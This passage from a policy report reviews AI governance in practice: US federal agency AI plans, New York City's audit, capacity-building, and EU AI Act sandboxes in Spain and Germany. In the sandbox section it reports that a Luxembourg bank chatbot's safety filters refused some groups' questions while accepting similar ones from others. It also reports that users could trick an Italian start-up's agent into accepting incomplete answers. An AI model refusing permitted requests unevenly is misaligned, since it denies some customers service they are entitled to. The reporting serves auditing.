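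Templates also go out of date. GovTech's *Ohio's School AI Policy Expected to Evolve With Technology* reported that a senior Ohio education official expects the state to keep revising its model. A district's copy doesn't change with it, and the school board has to vote on each amendment. Boards that subscribe to a policy service can get revised text to vote on, as Niles and Perry did in 2026, but they then depend on the service to decide which changes are worth making.

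## What changed when guidance, deadlines or staff were added

The US government has tried giving its own agencies a template, a deadline and a named official to take charge. In 2019 a presidential order required 40 agencies to publish plans for following OMB's guidance on regulating AI, and only five (12%) did. In 2024 an OMB memorandum, since replaced by M-25-21, required agencies to publish plans for managing their own use of AI. By that October, 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published either a plan or a statement that they used no AI. This comparison comes from *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford white paper by Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025).

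OMB had made the job easier by 2024. It supplied a template and told agencies to post their plans at the same address on their websites. A central government site also listed many of the plans. The five earlier plans had been scattered across different websites, so searchers may also have missed others.

The two groups of agencies differ because the 35 leave out most small agencies, which are less likely to publish. When Wang and colleagues counted agencies of all sizes and treated bureaus as covered by their parent department's plan, 55 of 86 had published (64%). That is still about five times the 2019 rate, so the choice of agencies explains only part of the rise.

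The tasks differed too. An agency that didn't regulate AI could easily think the 2019 order had little to do with it, whereas by 2024 most large agencies were using AI themselves and the White House was pressing them about it. The template, deadline, central list and political attention all arrived together, so the comparison can't show which of them worked. The 24 September deadline probably helped, although 13 of the 35 agencies missed it. Eight of those published within weeks.

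### What the plans contained

Wang and colleagues also scored the 42 full plans against 18 items from OMB's template. They had to reconstruct the template from sentences that several agencies had copied into their plans. Some agencies had copied the template's instruction to describe any barriers to the responsible use of AI, much as two Ohio school boards copied the state's side note into their policies.

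| What the plan covered | Share of the 42 plans |
|---|---|
| An internal AI governance body | 88% |
| Which offices sit on it | 79% |
| What it should achieve | 76% |
| How it will achieve that | 33% |
| Internal guidance on generative AI | 60% |
| Safeguards for generative AI | 33% |
| How those safeguards work | 21% |

Most agencies named a committee, but few explained how it would do its work. This is consistent with box-ticking, though the scores can't prove it. The memorandum did not require a plan to address every item, so an agency may have had safeguards that its plan left out. Agencies also promised future work in their plans, and Wang and colleagues could not check whether they had changed how they chose or used AI.

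The template did not lead agencies to interpret the rules the same way either. Under the same memorandum, the Social Security Administration blocked most staff from outside generative AI services to protect sensitive data, while the State Department allowed generative AI but required a person to review every output, whoever it was for. Both policies may be sensible, since the two agencies hold different data.

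Of the 42 plans, 28 (67%) named barriers to using AI responsibly, most often a lack of money, expertise or computing infrastructure. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded". Some agencies also blamed the wording, including the Treasury, which complained that federal definitions of AI kept changing. The plans are only weak evidence that capacity is a bigger problem than vagueness, because agencies that hope for larger budgets have a reason to mention money.

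The memorandum also required each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer. Of the 80 publicly named officers, 71 (89%) already held another post, most often chief information officer. Some officers told Wang and colleagues that holding two posts suited small agencies, where the work might not fill a full-time job. Officers in larger agencies said that questions from Congress, auditors and journalists left them too little time for anything else.

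Outside the Defense Department, agencies that requested funds for the officer's work asked for $270,000 on average, enough for perhaps one or two senior staff. Only 20 agencies requested staff to support the officer, and apart from Defense they wanted between one and nine people. Officers with so little time and help may not achieve what staff responsible for diversity did in the diversity programmes Kalev and colleagues studied.

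Wang and colleagues concluded from their interviews that short deadlines and a narrow focus on risk management could encourage "compliance theater". The interviewees were anonymous volunteers and may not be representative of other officers. Still, the April 2026 inventories also had gaps, even though OMB had by then given agencies a standard set of risk questions.

### New York City three years later

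In 2023 the New York State Comptroller criticised how New York City's government oversaw its own AI, after auditing agencies that included the police, the schools and the buildings department. The Comptroller's staff followed up and reported on 27 August 2026 that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had only "partially implemented" each of the three 2023 recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. These were to adopt a common AI framework, find gaps in existing policies, and put effective policies in place.

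The office had written definitions, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks. It had not finished its requirements for approving tools, procedures for checking data quality, monitoring of accuracy and bias, or rules on acceptable use. Most of the unfinished work involved the harder task of deciding when a tool is good enough.

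Agencies could also avoid much of the new process. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city conducted risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and relied on agencies to report their own tools. The auditors found that agencies still disagreed on what counted as AI despite the new definitions, so some may exempt their own tools, as the state's Department of Motor Vehicles did with facial recognition.

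The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2024) was much more positive than the audit, counting 30 of 37 planned actions as "initiated or completed" after one year. Both accounts could be accurate, because the city's report counts actions that have only been started as progress, while the audit counts them as unfinished. The city also reported a record number of algorithmic tools in March 2026, which could reflect better reporting, more use of AI, or both.

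City law now requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to review agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, but by late summer the city had budgeted for six posts and announced nothing more. If it opens, researchers could compare the tools agencies reported voluntarily with those its staff find. A large difference would suggest that giving someone the authority to look for tools matters more than writing another definition of them.

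### Building capacity first

Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, argues that governments should build the skills to use AI effectively before they add more rules. Pahlka describes a "cascade of rigidity", in which each office in a department rewrites a sensible law a little more strictly until staff at the bottom receive a checklist.

The Federal Information Security Management Act offers about 300 security measures for software. The law lets a team choose the measures that suit its system, but officials often make teams adopt all 300, which can take months and leaves less time for testing. Several managers have to approve each launch, and most of them can't judge which measures matter. They may get the blame if they approve a shorter list and something goes wrong, but not for demanding too much.

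Pahlka also describes what amounts to an informal norm in federal hiring. Personnel staff usually screen applicants alone, and many officials wrongly believe that the law bars, for instance, data scientists from assessing other data scientists. Two federal offices have run a successful trial in which experts did the assessing. Better wording would not correct the officials' belief, since the law never contained the ban.

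The same could happen with AI rules. Pahlka reports that after early AI guidance came out, one official told researchers that certain health data programmes could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic statistics. Somebody eventually corrected the mistake. Pahlka expects many of the new Chief AI Officers to add another approval step to projects.

Pahlka chose these cases because they went wrong, and there is no comparison to show how often rules harden in this way. The prediction that agencies will be too cautious also fits poorly with the Department of Homeland Security, which exempted 46 uses that OMB presumed to be high-impact. Agencies may be cautious about new tools but lenient about existing ones, because officials avoid blame by blocking a purchase but may have to switch off a system already in use if they apply the rules strictly. Researchers could test this by comparing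 how the same agency labels new and existing tools.

The best numbers on building capacity come from health care. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses the spread of electronic health records in the US. From 2011 the government paid doctors and hospitals to adopt them, but small and rural providers lagged behind. Regional centres gave these providers technical and legal help and advice on choosing a vendor. By 2014, 89% of the providers that used the centres had adopted at least part of an electronic record system, compared with 58% of those that did not.

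Providers were not randomly assigned to the centres, so those that signed up may have been more motivated from the start. The centres also worked alongside the payments, so this is better evidence for combining incentives with help than for help alone. Installing a record system is easier to verify than making reasonable efforts against discrimination.

Gulamali and colleagues want a similar network for AI, in which well-equipped hospitals, universities, law firms and vendors would help smaller providers choose, test and monitor tools. A pilot that began in 2024 supports four community health centres and one community hospital. An independent evaluation was under way in October 2025 but had not yet produced findings. Some of Gulamali's co-authors work for law firms or for Epic, the records vendor, and such organisations could receive funding under the plan. These organisations would also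 teach small clinics what the rules mean, so Hill's point about who does the teaching applies here.

### A common procedure or an exact threshold

In Langevin's comparison of four agencies' plans, agencies with few staff struggled to design their own procedures, which supports setting a common minimum procedure. The federal plans suggest that a common format gets more agencies to respond but does less to improve what they do. Wang and colleagues doubt that one process suits both agencies that have barely started with AI and those that already run many systems.

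A small trial of written guidance had a similar result. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) condensed the Act into 12 short items that software teams could add to their existing checklists and meetings. Eleven practitioners rated each item from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and feasibility, and were then interviewed. Regular human review of AI output had a median of 5 on all three. Recording how AI had influenced a piece of work had a median of only 3 for feasibility, because some teams had no way of doing it.

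People in heavily regulated industries knew more about the Act but did not find the items easier to adopt. An existing working relationship between compliance staff and developers did help. However, the participants only rated the items, and nobody measured whether teams that used them complied better. The researchers also recruited most participants through their own contacts.

One item in the guideline is to deploy AI systems in "sandbox environments" before normal use, and it cites the Act's article on regulatory sandboxes. Those sandboxes are voluntary, as Schrader and colleagues acknowledge, and a company needs a public authority to admit it. A team that copied the item into its checklist without reading the explanation might believe the law required this step.

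Exact thresholds would settle how much is enough, but the right number depends on the use. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, give the example of an object detector that is 99% accurate, which may be fine for a security camera that sends alerts but unacceptable in a driverless car. If the figure means that the detector spots 99 of every 100 people, a car that passes 300 pedestrians in a day would fail to detect about three of them.

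A threshold for one narrow use avoids this problem, but someone has to know enough to set it. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists have not settled on thresholds for bias, robustness, accuracy or explainability in most settings. A system can pass a standard bias test and still break the law as courts have interpreted it. Precise standards can also help organisations that want to do only the minimum, as the experiment with financial managers and leases suggested.

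Federal agencies mostly followed the exact instruction to post a plan at a given address, but their treatment of safeguards varied widely. A regulator could therefore specify what institutions must report, when, and in what form, and wait to set the required level of accuracy until it has seen enough reports. This would help only if someone read and compared the reports.

### What the first sandboxes produced

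Regulatory sandboxes are supposed to do this reading and comparing. Spain closed the first sandbox under the EU AI Act on 12 June 2026. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, reports that the sandbox received 44 applications and that 11 systems finished. The companies received training on their obligations and adapted their systems, and experts then checked whether the systems complied.

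The main product of Spain's AI Act sandbox so far is written guidance. In December 2025 Spain's AI supervisor published two introductory guides and thirteen technical ones, on subjects such as risk management and data, along with a checklist for each obligation (AESIA (2025)). These drew on work with real systems, which may make them more useful than a checklist written in advance. The sandbox's results have not yet been measured. The ministry's announcement does not include how many systems met the requirements, what the work cost, or what companies changed, and it does not compare participants with companies that applied but did not take part.

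Germany ran a sandbox simulation with two medical device makers for about five months. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), the final report by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur and its partners, describes the simulation as useful for working out how to run a sandbox. The authorities could not test either product, because both were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use. The authorities gave guidance on what regulators would expect but no legal advice.

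The German report recommends that the sandbox admit only companies with a legal uncertainty that matters to others and that a lawyer could not simply resolve. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it excludes most of the people who struggle with vague AI rules. A school that wants to know whether a product is high-risk will have to read what the sandbox publishes. The authorities would publish a company's exit report only with its consent, although the German report recommends that they also issue general summaries.

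In 2026 five EU members were setting up sandboxes, four had said they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Landa-Oregi and colleagues write that some national authorities have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI. The researchers have built a tool that helps companies and authorities choose tests and read the results together, but they have not yet evaluated it. If authorities can't judge the tests, companies may get different answers about the same product from sandboxes in different countries.

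Buscemi and colleagues propose a shared method for such assessments, named after its steps: map, assess, report, learn, adapt. An institution works out which tests a legal duty calls for, runs them, and reports the results in a form that others can compare. Regulators and institutions then use the results to revise their practice, and the process repeats.

Testers checked a Luxembourg bank's chatbot for discrimination, beginning with seven customer characteristics, such as country of origin. After a workshop with customer service staff, the list grew to eleven. The staff wrote more than a hundred test questions in three languages. The tests found no open discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filters refused some groups' questions while accepting similar ones from others. The bank decided to adjust the filters.

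The second trial involved an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies write data protection impact assessments. Legal experts played the part of the national authority. The agent performed differently in English, Italian and French, and users could trick it into accepting incomplete answers. The start-up added safeguards and agreed to test in every language it planned to offer. But it had to pay for its own computing, which limited the testing, and nobody with expertise in data protection law helped judge the answers.

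In both trials the companies did more than produce documents, which suggests they weren't just ticking boxes. But both companies were willing participants and worked closely with researchers who had designed the method. Thorough testing alone might have found the same faults. Buscemi and colleagues accept that the cases don't show that the method improved the outcome. Showing that would take a controlled comparison.

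Finance has more experience with sandboxes, but a 2025 review of a decade of them by the legal scholar Hilary Allen, which Buscemi and colleagues cite, found limited evidence that what helped the participating firms had also improved regulation more widely. Spain's guides are an attempt to do better, and their value will depend on whether companies outside the sandbox use them.

### After the postponement

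The Digital Omnibus delayed the EU's sandboxes as well as its high-risk duties. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up a sandbox, a year later than planned and four months before the duties begin for systems in the Act's listed areas. A company that entered a sandbox opened on the deadline would probably still be in it when its duties began, since the German simulation took five months and the Spanish sandbox ran for more than a year. The original timetable was worse because the sandbox deadline and the start of those duties fell on the same day.

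Extra time alone may not achieve much. A presidential order and a draft memorandum gave US agencies about a year's notice of the 2024 requirements, but 13 of the 35 large agencies still missed the deadline for their plans. New York City had three years to act on the Comptroller's recommendations. Companies that put off work on the EU Act may also expect another delay.

The argument for the delay is that guidance was also late. Companies preparing for August 2026 would have had to guess at requirements that standards bodies and the Commission had not finished explaining. With another sixteen months, companies can read the Spanish guides and the Commission's examples before they redesign anything. The existing guidance also needs updating. AESIA said it would revise its guides once the EU had approved the amendment, and the guideline by Schrader and colleagues, published in August 2026, still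 gave that month as the start of the high-risk duties.

Lai and colleagues' survey asked in early 2026, before the postponement took effect, how many hours people spend on regulation. Putting the same question to a larger group of similar people now and again in late 2027 could help show which effect is stronger. If hours fell and then rose sharply, that would suggest companies had stopped work and waited. The two new deadlines allow another check, because the duties for AI inside regulated products start eight months after those for the listed areas. If deadlines drive the work, companies with systems in the listed areas should resume it first. If guidance drives it, each group should resume when usable guidance for its kind of system appears.
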